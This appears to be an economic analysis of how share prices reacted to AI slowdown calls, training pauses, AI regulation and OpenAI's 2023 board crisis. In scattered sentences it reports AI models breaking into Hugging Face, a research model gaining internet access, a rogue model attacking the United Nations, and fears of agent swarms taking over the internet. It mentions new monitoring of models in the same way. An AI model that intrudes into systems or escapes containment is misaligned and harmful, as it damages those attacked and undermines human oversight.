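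Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five trading days after 4 September, according to 第一财经. American exchanges were closed for Labor Day on 7 September, so the fifth day was Monday 14 September, when Nvidia fell 3.36%. It had therefore lost about 5.1% over the four trading days before Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, more than it lost on the Monday after it.

Monday's abnormal return understates the full effect if investors had already been selling because the researchers' warnings made a slowdown more likely. If they had been selling for other reasons, some of Monday's fall may have continued that trend. The five-day fall of 8.32% does not show which explanation is right, because its standard error is about 4.5%, giving a t-statistic of only −1.9 even before adjusting for the market.

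### A warning as well as a request

Investors learned from the essay about a danger as well as a proposed constraint. According to APA, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply, with CrowdStrike up 13.85% and Palo Alto Networks up 13.1%. A slowdown alone should, if anything, reduce demand for protection against AI hackers, so these gains probably reflect the warning. They are good evidence that investors were not reacting only to the proposed constraint. The warning may have affected chip shares too, because investors who learn that AI models are more dangerous than they thought may expect stricter laws, more accidents or more capable products, whatever the developers decide.

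### Three explanations from analysts

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the sellers of AI infrastructure much more than the hyperscalers. If AI progress slowed, he argued, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and keep earning money from their existing ones. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which raised its cash flow because it kept using the ones it had.

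Luria's account fits most of the closing prices. Chipmakers and companies that equip data centres fell. Corning, which makes optical fibre, lost 13.69%, and Siemens Energy, which supplies turbines to data centres, lost more than 8%. Amazon doesn't fit well, because it fell despite spending as heavily as the others. Its large stake in Anthropic might explain the difference, but Google also had one, and Alphabet rose more than any of the others.

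The technology analyst Dan Ives thought a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give other companies time to catch up. This would explain the gains at Meta and Alphabet, which have competing models. It could also explain why software companies rose, with Adobe, ServiceNow and Workday gaining between 4% and 7.4%, since investors had been worried that AI developers would replace some of their products. But rivals trying to catch up need chips, so Ives's account does not explain why chip shares fell.

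Ives also pointed out that China was not slowing down. Shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that trade in Hong Kong, should have risen if investors had expected Chinese developers to benefit, but they fell 9.08% and 6.52% respectively. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) had announced the day before that it was raising about $5 billion, and share prices tend to fall when companies issue new stock. Roytburg cited the fundraising in support of Ives's point. MiniMax's fall is harder to reconcile with Ives's argument, although technology shares were falling across Asia.

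Other analysts doubted that much would slow down. Luria noted that no developer had announced a moratorium on training, and he thought that either everybody would slow down or nobody would. The research firm Bernstein argued that a slowdown was not a pause and that demand for chips came more from inference (running finished models for users) than from training. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS didn't expect a massive slowdown either, since the leading developers had recently launched large infrastructure projects. But he saw a serious new risk for chipmakers, because investors' expectations already depended on data-centre construction going very well.

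These doubts are compatible with the fall in chip shares. The price change equals the change in the probability of a slowdown times its cost, so investors can think a slowdown is unlikely and still sell. If the essay raised the chance of a real slowdown from 5% to 15%, Nvidia's abnormal return of −2.4% would imply that a slowdown would cost the company 24% of its value. If the chance rose by only three percentage points, the implied cost would be 80%, which is hard to believe if inference accounts for most of the demand.

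### What happened to OpenAI's value

SoftBank is the obvious listed proxy for OpenAI. Its shares fell as much as 13% during the day, their steepest drop since 17 July, and closed 11% lower (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*).

If OpenAI made up half of SoftBank's value, an 11% fall would imply that OpenAI had lost 22%. That would be a surprisingly large response to an essay that halted nothing, and SoftBank was also in the news that day because Bloomberg reported that the company had secured an $11.87 billion loan to fund its investment in OpenAI. SoftBank had also recently borrowed $10 billion against its existing stake. Debt makes a company's shares more sensitive to the value of its assets, because lenders must be repaid in full before shareholders get anything.

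OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing makes the price still harder to interpret. SoftBank must wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares on the open market, which is a problem for a company with large debts. Altman gave safety as the reason for the delay, so a researcher measuring the total effect of OpenAI's caution might count the delay as part of the event. A researcher measuring the cost of slower training should treat it as confounding news.

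Microsoft owned more of OpenAI than SoftBank did, and its shares rose 2.03%. The two companies' share prices moved in opposite directions, so at most one can have moved in the same direction as OpenAI's value.

### The following days

Share prices kept falling on Tuesday 15 September. The S&P 500 lost 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026), which linked the fall to the expected rise in interest rates. Nvidia opened 0.92% higher that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon opened slightly lower, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初普跌，苹果跌0.52%，谷歌跌0.41%* (2026). This slightly reversed Monday's pattern, but opening prices are noisy.

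The Nasdaq recovered to a record high within about a week, and memory-chip shares rose with it, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初涨跌不一，英伟达跌0.22%* (2026). On 23 September, the S&P 500 closed at 7,706.05 and the Nasdaq at 26,936.04, according to 21世纪经济报道's *谷歌市值一夜跌近9400亿元，美股存储芯片下挫，金银油集体拉升* (2026). Those levels were 0.6% and 2.3% higher than on the Friday before the essay.

The recovery is weak evidence that investors panicked and then changed their minds. If the S&P 500 has a daily standard deviation of 1%, its return over the seven trading days after 14 September has a standard deviation of about 2.6%, so a rise of about 1% is unremarkable. The index could also recover without chipmakers regaining what they lost relative to their customers. The recovery does show that the call for a slowdown did not start a lasting fall in the whole market.

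### OpenAI's pause in August

A month before Amodei's essay, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a method of improving models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks. When it disclosed the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI said it paused because its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and because its researchers had concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help.

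The event date is the day the pause was disclosed, not the day it began. The news was public by 2:23 p.m. in New York, when *Time* published *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), leaving 97 minutes of trading. A study of the announcement should therefore compare how Microsoft's shares moved that afternoon, and SoftBank's in Tokyo the next morning, with how they moved during the same hours on ordinary days.

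Such a study would probably detect no reaction, because a two-week delay lowers a developer's value by less than 0.4%. If OpenAI shares made up 7% of Microsoft's value, Microsoft would lose about 0.03%. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, Microsoft's shares would typically move about 0.4% in half an hour, some fifteen times that loss. If there were a visible reaction, investors would probably have inferred that the larger run would stay on hold for months, or that Astra was more capable than they had thought.

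The pause also came with new monitoring, which needed about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used for inference. Deutscher thought this could eventually lead OpenAI to raise its prices, but it meant extra demand for chipmakers. A safety constraint that requires developers to monitor their models closely could therefore help Nvidia and hurt the developer. Most people would expect the opposite after seeing chip shares fall following a call for a slowdown.

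### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, and don't establish when investors heard about the pause. US stock markets were also closed on 20 September, a Sunday.

An event study that uses the pause's start date could find a positive reaction, because the Nasdaq set its record in the first two trading days of the pause. The record would be evidence of investors' approval only if they knew about the pause and had no other reason to buy. A study that uses a later date in the pause could find a negative reaction. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) reports that shares fell on 28 September, when investors faced news of the war with Iran and of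 a rogue OpenAI model attacking the United Nations. Even without the war, that fall would combine the effects of the pause and the incident.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known earlier call for a pause was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Musk.

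The letter was dated 22 March 2023, but most news outlets reported it on 29 March. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 22 March, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and rose 1.4% on 29 March, as worries about American banks eased, so the choice of date reverses the apparent reaction to the letter. We cannot infer what investors thought of the letter from either movement.

A large reaction was unlikely because few of the signatories could stop the leading developers from training models. If the letter raised the chance of a six-month pause by one percentage point, and a pause would have reduced a developer's value by 4.7%, the letter would have reduced that value by about 0.05%. No pause followed. The calls for restraint in September 2026, by contrast, came from people who ran the companies that would have to exercise it.

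### Other bad days for AI shares

Chip shares fell sharply on several days in 2026 without any call for a slowdown. On 5 June, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 10% after Broadcom reported disappointing demand for its AI chips and after strong employment figures raised fears about interest rates (杨, *美国芯片股单日蒸发逾万亿美元市值，费城半导体指数创六年最大单日跌幅*). On 24 July, the index lost 4.25% amid worries about AI spending and memory prices (券商中国, *凌晨，全线大跌！美股“AI交易”裂痕加深*, 2026).

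The next table allows for the market by assuming that the chip index moves 2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500.

| Date | Chip index | S&P 500 | Chip index after allowing for the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | −10% | −2.3% | −5.4% |
| 24 July | −4.25% | +0.05% | −4.35% |
| 14 September | −5.86% | −0.48% | −4.90% |

By this rough measure, the reaction to the slowdown call was similar in size to the other two. A proper placebo test would rank 14 September against every trading day, not just days that made headlines. But the September fall was not unique, since there were two comparable falls in the previous three and a half months.

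Shares in chipmakers and their customers also diverged on 24 July, when Alphabet and Microsoft rose slightly while all 30 companies in the chip index fell. Investors seem to have sold chip shares whenever they expected less spending on AI, whether for safety or financial reasons. The wider gap in September is better evidence of lower expected spending than of a dislike of safety constraints.

Larger falls followed later in the year. On 20 November, a sell-off in AI shares took the S&P 500 down 3.70% and the Nasdaq down 5.28%, according to 经济日报's *美AI科技股崩盘原因* (2026). Anthropic's shares, on their second day of trading, fell 8.5%. If they also move 2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, the market accounts for 7.4 points of that fall.

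On 4 December, Nvidia fell almost 8%, more than twice as much as on the Monday after Amodei's essay. According to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026), two reports contributed to the fall. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported late on Thursday that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, although the company had expected nearly 20% more. On Friday, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

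The late filing alone can explain Nvidia's fall, particularly since American regulators were already investigating the company. CoreWeave, a cloud company whose customers include OpenAI, fell 12%, which is better evidence that the report on OpenAI's revenue mattered. Its competitors Nebius and Iren each fell 11%. But all three companies depend on confidence in AI spending, which trouble at Nvidia could also damage. Prices from the minutes around the Semafor report could help separate the effects of the two pieces of news, because investors had known about OpenAI's revenue since the night before.

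Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day. Deutscher suggested that investors may have seen OpenAI's trouble raising money as good for Anthropic. That is plausible, but 4% is only half a standard deviation if Anthropic's shares typically move 8% a day.

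## What studies of AI regulation have found

Most event studies of AI regulation cover companies that use AI, because there are far more of them than listed developers. A rule can affect the two groups in opposite ways. For example, a law that forces a developer to charge less for its model transfers money from the developer to its customers.

These studies also tend to compare companies with one another, since a whole market moves for too many reasons to isolate the effect of one rule. Suppose a law lowers the value of companies with experience of regulation by 0.2% and the value of inexperienced companies by 0.7%. The gap is 0.5 percentage points, the same as if the law had raised the value of experienced companies by 0.8% and inexperienced ones by 0.3%. Such a comparison can show which companies a rule favours, but not whether investors thought it would help or hurt companies overall.

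### The first draft of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft banned some uses of AI and required conformity assessment, a system of checks adapted from EU product safety law, for others, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, is an event study of that proposal. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement. The researchers attribute this to "jurisdictional capital", experience of operating under EU rules that helps a company cope with new ones.

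Looking at the two traits together removes a lot of unrelated news. The returns in this table are invented.

| | Slow AI hiring | Fast AI hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Little presence in the EU | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| Deep presence in the EU | −0.3% | +0.6% |

Good news about AI raised the shares of companies that were hiring quickly by 0.4%, and bad news about Europe lowered the shares of companies with extensive EU operations by 0.3%. A company with both traits should therefore have gained 0.1%, but it gained 0.6%, which is 0.5 percentage points more than the two effects explain. Only news that particularly affects companies expanding their AI work in Europe can distort this result. Such news came out the same day, when the Commission also proposed new rules for machinery, including machines that use AI.

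Other results in the paper fit the researchers' explanation. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, which would bear most of the law's burden, and for companies that had dealt with similar rules before. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect. Companies with a deep EU presence and growing AI staff also increased the European share of their revenue when their competitors were less established there.

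The higher returns could simply mean that experienced companies expected to pay less to comply. The revenue result is better evidence that the law acts as a barrier to rivals, since it suggests experienced companies won European business from the others. But a company's revenue can shift towards Europe for many reasons unrelated to the law, which wasn't yet in force.

The Commission had outlined its plans in a white paper in February 2020, and a draft of the law leaked a week before the Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021. Returns around that date therefore capture only part of the effect. Every company in the sample also shares the same event date, so the result needs checking against placebo dates.

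The 2021 draft regulated AI mainly according to how people used it and had no special rules for general-purpose models. It was published 19 months before ChatGPT, and lawmakers added duties for the developers of such models later. The IMF result is therefore weak evidence of how investors value the parts of the AI Act that now constrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

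Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 came as much more of a surprise. On 20 March, OpenAI took the service offline after finding a flaw that exposed some users' chat histories and personal information. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and announced the decision the next day. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses until 28 April. By then, it had added age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training.

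Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Italy's ChatGPT ban to estimate the chatbot's value to Italian companies. The regulator gave no public warning and acted over privacy rather than economic events, so the ban avoids two common problems with dating regulatory news.

A study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. The researchers thought they couldn't accurately estimate how the market would have moved without the ban, so they compared companies by their exposure to ChatGPT. Their main measure of exposure came from earlier researchers, who had asked ChatGPT which tasks in each occupation it could perform or improve.

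Shares in the most exposed industries, information and professional services, lagged those in the least exposed by 1.50% over three days and 5.48% over the whole ban. Bertomeu and colleagues then matched Italian companies with other European companies of similar size, profitability and industry. In this comparison, highly exposed Italian companies lost about 9% during the ban. Two other measures of exposure, based on investors' online searches and on mentions of AI in earnings calls, gave losses of 6.8% and 8.7%.

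These losses are too large to be the direct cost of a month without ChatGPT. A $100 share that pays $5 a year pays out about 0.4% of its price in a month, so even if the ban had wiped out all of an exposed company's profits for April, it should have cost shareholders far less than 9%. Fear that the ban would become permanent or that more rules would follow is also an unlikely explanation. If the ban had raised the chance of permanently losing access to such tools by 30 percentage points, a 9% fall would imply that the loss would destroy 30% of an exposed company's value, which is hard to believe of a product that was four months old.

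If investors had feared a permanent ban, the shares should have recovered when ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery over the next two months. They suggest investors still worried about future privacy rules, but the shares may instead have fallen for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

The difference between exposed and unexposed industries could be noise. If the gap between them normally has a standard deviation of 1% a day, the three-day fall has a t-statistic of −0.9, and the fall over the ban's 19 trading days has one of −1.3. The matched comparison should be less noisy, though it still relies on a single month.

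The researchers checked whether exposed companies suffer more from any bad news about Italy by looking at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's gave Italy's government debt a negative outlook. Exposed companies did not fall in the same way then, which helps rule out that explanation, but one placebo date is not enough to tell how often they lose 9% in an ordinary month.

Another study suggests that the ban was easy to evade. It found that Italian programmers' output recovered within days, while searches for ways around the block increased. Bertomeu and colleagues reply that listed companies often restrict what their staff can install, so their employees may have found it harder to get around the block.

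Smaller and newer companies lost the most. This fits the idea that ChatGPT helps small companies catch up with large ones, so a ban would protect established businesses. This is a version of the barriers-to-rivals channel that operates among the developer's customers rather than among developers. It could also explain the flat result for the whole market, since listed companies tend to be large and their shares may have gained a little from the protection.

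The ban also stopped investors from using ChatGPT, which complicates the result for small companies. During the ban, analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, especially for companies with few analysts and institutional investors. People pay less for shares that are expensive to trade, so some small companies may have lost value because their investors couldn't use ChatGPT, even if the companies didn't need it.

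### European companies that mention the AI Act

The IMF paper found that investors rewarded companies well placed to comply with EU rules. But *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) found no significant evidence that a company's shares do better when it mentions those rules in announcing an AI project.

One study examined 526 AI announcements made from 2015 to 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies. Shares lost an average of 0.176% over three days, or about €70 million for a company worth €40 billion. The losses were smaller if the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made the announcement after the release of ChatGPT. References to EU regulatory frameworks such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

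That is weak evidence that investors ignore regulation, because the comparison probably had little power. For the average loss to be significant at the 5% level, its standard error can be at most about 0.09%. Suppose the standard error was 0.09% and 50 of the 526 announcements mentioned EU rules. The researchers could then reliably detect a difference between those announcements and the rest only if it was at least about 0.9 percentage points, five times the average reaction.

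Companies also choose whether to mention the AI Act. One may do so because it has prepared well, and another because its project faces unusually strict requirements. Investors might welcome the first announcement and dislike the second, so the average reaction could be near zero. A reference to the Act also usually contains no news about the law itself, which investors can read for themselves. Keil and colleagues therefore tested whether investors value talk about compliance rather than what the AI Act costs.

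### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 came closer to a safety constraint on developers. It directed the government to require companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results. It also covered privacy, immigration, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025), Kris Shen sorted companies into five groups by how much of their analyst calls concerned AI. Over the ten trading days after the order, the group that discussed AI most underperformed the group that discussed it least by 1.84% (t = −2.49). In the same comparison after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the group that discussed AI most outperformed by 1.49% (t = 2.72).

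The loss after Biden's order shrank when Shen left out large companies, and the gain after ChatGPT's launch shrank when Shen left out small ones. Shen concludes that regulation mainly threatens large companies already established in AI, while new technology mainly helps companies just starting to use it. This supports the compliance-cost channel and counts against the idea that investors saw the order as a barrier protecting the largest companies, whose shares should then have done better than the rest.

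The ten-day window makes the result fragile. The S&P 500 rose about 6% during it as worries about interest rates eased. If Shen's estimates overstated the difference in beta between the two groups by just 0.3, this would create a false loss of about 1.8 points, almost exactly the reported effect. The window also misses the first and probably most informative day of trading. It starts the day after Biden signed the order, but the White House had published a summary early on the day of the signing.

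Shen weighted every company in a group equally, so Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each counted no more than a small company that talked a lot about AI. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how investors valued the reporting duty for developers.

The next table sets out whom each rule was aimed at and whose shares the researchers studied.

| Rule | Main aim | Who had to comply | Whose shares researchers compared |
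|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | Product safety and basic rights | Mostly sellers and users of high-risk AI | Companies hiring AI staff |
| Italian ban | Privacy | OpenAI | Companies that might use ChatGPT |
| EU rules mentioned in announcements | Product safety and basic rights | Mostly sellers and users of high-risk AI | Large and medium-sized European companies |
| Biden's order | Security and safety, among many others | Developers and government agencies | Companies that discuss AI with analysts |

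None of the four studies measures how a safety rule for developers affected the developers' own shares.

### Why a risk premium differs from an event reaction

Researchers can also ask whether investors demand a higher return, called a risk premium, for holding shares that are vulnerable to AI rules. They estimate this premium from average returns over years, so they need no event date.

An event study and a study of later returns can find effects with opposite signs. In the earlier example, a share with a $5 dividend growing 5% a year was worth $100 at a discount rate of 10%. If investors start to worry about AI rules and demand 10.5%, the price falls to about $91, and new buyers can expect to earn 10.5% a year. The event study would find a 9% loss, while the study of later returns would find a gain of half a percentage point a year. That higher return reflects investors' worry about the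 rules, not approval of them.

Kris Shen found a very large premium of this kind. From 2009 to 2024, the tenth of companies that discussed AI most earned monthly returns 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points higher than the tenth that discussed it least, depending on which other influences on returns Shen controlled for. These figures weight companies by value, so large companies dominate. When every company counted equally, those that discussed AI most had lower returns than those that discussed it least. Shen argues that large companies earn a premium for regulatory risk, while investors accept lower returns from small ones because those companies stand to gain when AI advances.

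Fear of regulation probably can't explain a premium as large as 0.67% a month, or about 8% a year. If investors demanded an 18% annual return instead of 10% on the $100 share and expected that to continue, its price would fall to about $38. Regulatory uncertainty would have to destroy more than 60% of the share's value.

Much of the return could be luck, because AI may have advanced faster than investors expected. That would have raised AI companies' returns even if investors had demanded no premium. Borri and colleagues raise this possibility for their own sample, in which companies with high AI exposure also earned higher returns. Much of that gain built up gradually, outside the weeks when developers released major models.

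Shen tried to avoid this problem by estimating expected returns from option prices, which don't depend on how the shares later performed. For companies in the S&P 500, this gave a gap of 0.45% to 0.73% a month, so luck may not explain everything. But another method, designed to allow for influences researchers have overlooked, gave mostly insignificant results. Even if the premium for AI exposure is real, that would not show that regulation caused it. Investors might demand higher returns because AI companies would suffer most if spending on AI collapsed.

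### A misinformation factor made of policy news

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) distinguished between kinds of AI risk using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Shen used software to sort the articles' contents into 18 topics, discarded four that had little about AI risk, and matched the other 14 to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. Four categories had enough matching news for a daily measure of coverage.

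Shen then estimated how each company's shares had moved with unexpected changes in coverage over the previous three months, and compared returns in the following month. Only misinformation news had a reliable effect. The 20% of companies whose shares had responded most positively to it returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the 20% whose shares had responded most negatively, after Shen allowed for standard influences such as company size.

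The misinformation measure has a misleading name, because it comes from a single topic that covers elections, politics, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks mostly reflect governance news, including the development of the EU AI Act, Biden's order and voluntary promises by technology companies. Shen therefore suggests that it measures policy clarity, since companies know more about the rules they will face when there is more coverage.

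The premium is positive, as expected if more coverage means clearer rules. Shares that rise with coverage would then do badly when policy becomes uncertain, so investors should demand higher returns on them. If more coverage instead meant that misinformation was getting worse, these shares would protect investors against bad news, and investors should accept lower returns. Shen also found that these companies invest more, and earlier research suggests that policy uncertainty discourages investment.

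But the measure counts articles about policy regardless of whether the news makes the rules clearer. Coverage follows both a new bill, which opens a question about the rules, and a signature that settles one, such as Newsom's on SB 53. Shen treats both the proposal and the passage of the EU's AI Act as gains in clarity, though the 2021 proposal began more than three years of argument over what the final law should contain.

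A policy-clarity measure should also tend to rise when policy uncertainty falls. Shen compared all four news measures with daily changes in a widely used index of economic policy uncertainty and several other market measures. No correlation was stronger than 0.045 in either direction. This result doesn't support the policy-clarity reading, although the index covers taxes, trade and much else, so it could miss uncertainty about AI.

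The premium was also significant before ChatGPT, when AI policy received much less attention. In 2016, 0.31% of the newspaper's articles were about AI and risk, compared with 7.70% in 2025. Investors seem unlikely to have cared enough about AI rules then to demand a premium of around 6% a year. The measure may instead reflect news about elections or social media companies.

It is also doubtful that the two groups of companies really differed in their exposure to this news. The gap in their estimated sensitivity shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen sorted them. One reason may be that Shen paired each day's news with the next trading day's returns, to avoid using information that investors didn't yet have. If share prices usually react within a day, much of the response had already happened by then.

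The statistical evidence for the premium is mixed. Before adjustment for other influences, the gap was 0.43% a month, with a t-statistic of only 1.5. The adjusted figures have t-statistics of up to 2.23, but significance would require about 2.5 after correcting for testing four kinds of risk. Shen also used a second method, which estimates the reward for exposure across all companies at once, and got a significant result in all 30 versions. Those versions reuse the same news and share prices, so their results are far from independent.

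Kris Shen's results also fit poorly with the policy-clarity reading. Biden's order made American policy clearer to companies, yet the companies most involved in AI did worse after it. Both findings could be right if the order's expected costs outweighed the benefit of greater clarity, or if the two papers picked out different companies.

Neither paper shows how investors price the danger of an AI system escaping control. The study based on ten years of news about AI risk has no separate test of AI safety risk, because none of the newspaper topics matched the MIT catalogue's category for AI safety, failures and limitations closely enough to produce a measure.

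### When governments loosen the rules

If a new constraint lowers share prices, removing it should raise them. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 is a poor test of this, because he had promised it during his campaign and investors could already expect it when he won the election in November. American exchanges were also closed that day for a public holiday. By the end of the next day, AI shares were reacting to Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

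The European Union loosened its rules more slowly. In July 2025, the Commission publicly ruled out delaying the AI Act, but in November it proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Those requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the member states' governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026 and the European Parliament approved its own on 26 March. They restored some duties the Commission had wanted to relax and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent. Parliament approved the final delay on 16 June, Perugini reports in *Europe's regulatory double bind*.

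The Commission's change of course in November 2025 is the most promising of these events, because its earlier refusal had made a delay look less likely. However, the press reported the plan nearly two weeks before the official proposal on 19 November. Nvidia published its quarterly results that same evening, which could also have moved AI shares the next day.

The delay itself was probably worth very little to shareholders. If compliance cost a company 1% of its profits every year, a 16-month delay, which the Commission proposed for many high-risk uses, would raise the company's value by about 0.06%, assuming a 10% discount rate and 5% growth. Investors might react more strongly if they took the delay as a sign that the EU would never fully enforce the law. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, argued that announcing strict rules and then postponing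 them would damage the EU's credibility.

Even a clear reaction to the delay would be weak evidence of how investors price safety constraints on developers, because the delay concerned high-risk uses of AI. The duties on developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force.

Trump's executive order against state AI laws, signed on 11 December 2025, was more relevant to developers because it threatened laws such as SB 53. There appears to be no event study of it. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), expected the order to have little practical effect in the short and medium term and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025) questioned whether federal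 agencies had the authority to override state laws as the order intended.

Investors could also easily anticipate the order. A draft had leaked in November, and Trump announced three days before signing that an order was coming. The Nasdaq fell 1.7% on Friday 12 December, the first full trading session after the signing. But the chipmaker Broadcom had reported results on Thursday evening, and its shares fell about 11% on Friday as investors worried about the profitability of AI. The Nasdaq's fall therefore doesn't show that investors wanted to keep the state laws.

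An earlier vote in Congress would make a better event to study. In the early hours of 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A compromise that might have saved the ban had collapsed hours before. If the ban would have raised a developer's value by 1%, and its chance of becoming law fell from 50% to 5% overnight, the developer's shares should have fallen by 0.45%. That is less than a third of a typical day's movement for shares with a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, so a researcher would need to combine the vote with other surprises about state laws to detect an effect.

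## Market reactions to governance disputes, weakened commitments and safety incidents

At about 3:30 p.m. New York time on Friday 17 November 2023, half an hour before the stock exchange closed, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman. The board ran a nonprofit that put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits, and it could dismiss him without investors' permission. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only a minute before the public, according to Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). The news was therefore almost a complete surprise, which is rare for an event of this kind.

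### Microsoft's shares, hour by hour

CNN (2023) put the announcement at around 3:30 p.m., and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* put the dismissal at 3:28. The prices below come from Jones (2023) in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* and from Databoks (2023). Thursday's close is calculated from the 1.68% fall that Cohen (2023) reported in *Sam Altman Departs OpenAI Over Board Communication Issues*.

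| Time in New York | Microsoft's share price |
|---|---|
| Thursday's close | $376.17 |
| Friday, just before the announcement | $373 |
| Friday, minutes after the announcement | $367 |
| Friday's close | $369.85 |
| Monday, midday | $378 |
| Monday's close | $377.44 |

Cohen attributed the whole 1.68% fall to the news of Altman's dismissal, but half of it happened before the announcement. Within minutes of the announcement, the shares fell by 1.6%, or about $45 billion, and they had recovered almost half of that by the close. If Microsoft's shares typically move 0.4% in half an hour, a fall of 1.6% is about four standard deviations. A careful study would subtract the market's return over the same minutes and wouldn't measure the fall to the lowest price. Even so, the fall is good evidence that investors thought the dismissal was bad for Microsoft.

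Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced overnight on Sunday that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Robison (2023) reported the announcement in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* by 3:46 a.m. on Monday. Microsoft's shares were up nearly 2% before trading opened (Bonnell and O'Brien, 2023) and closed up 2.05%.

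Some of that gain came from the market. *Nasdaq leads Wall Street's gains as Microsoft hits record high* (Carew and Khandekar, 2023) reports that the S&P 500 rose 0.74% on Monday, helped by lower bond yields. If Microsoft normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the index, its abnormal return was about +1.2%, or $32 billion. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, the t-statistic is only 0.8. The rise before the market opened is stronger evidence that investors liked the hiring, because it followed the news within hours and other news had less time to affect the price.

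### Why Microsoft's price can't value board oversight

OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. Even if Microsoft had owned half of the company, its stake would have been worth $43 billion, slightly less than Microsoft lost in those few minutes on Friday. The stake alone can't explain the fall unless investors thought OpenAI had become worthless. They probably also worried about the Microsoft products that used OpenAI's technology, from Office 365 to GitHub.

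Monday's gain is even less useful as a measure of OpenAI's value. Microsoft looked likely to hire Altman and perhaps most of OpenAI's staff, who were threatening to follow him. Jones wrote that OpenAI looked like "an empty shell". A researcher who used Microsoft's share price as a simple proxy for OpenAI's value would conclude that OpenAI had become more valuable that day.

Even a share price for OpenAI itself would not have isolated the effect of the board's power to dismiss Altman, because that power existed before 17 November. OpenAI had also warned investors that it had no obligation to make a profit. Investors then learned that the board would use its power with hardly any explanation, saying only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and that the staff might leave. If the board had given a detailed reason and appointed a successor whom the staff accepted, its use of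 the same power might have barely affected the price.

The market reaction to Altman's return, which OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November, doesn't isolate the value of oversight either, because his return ended the staff revolt and replaced most of the board at the same time. Investors could have welcomed the end of the revolt while disliking the change of board.

### The share sale that kept its price

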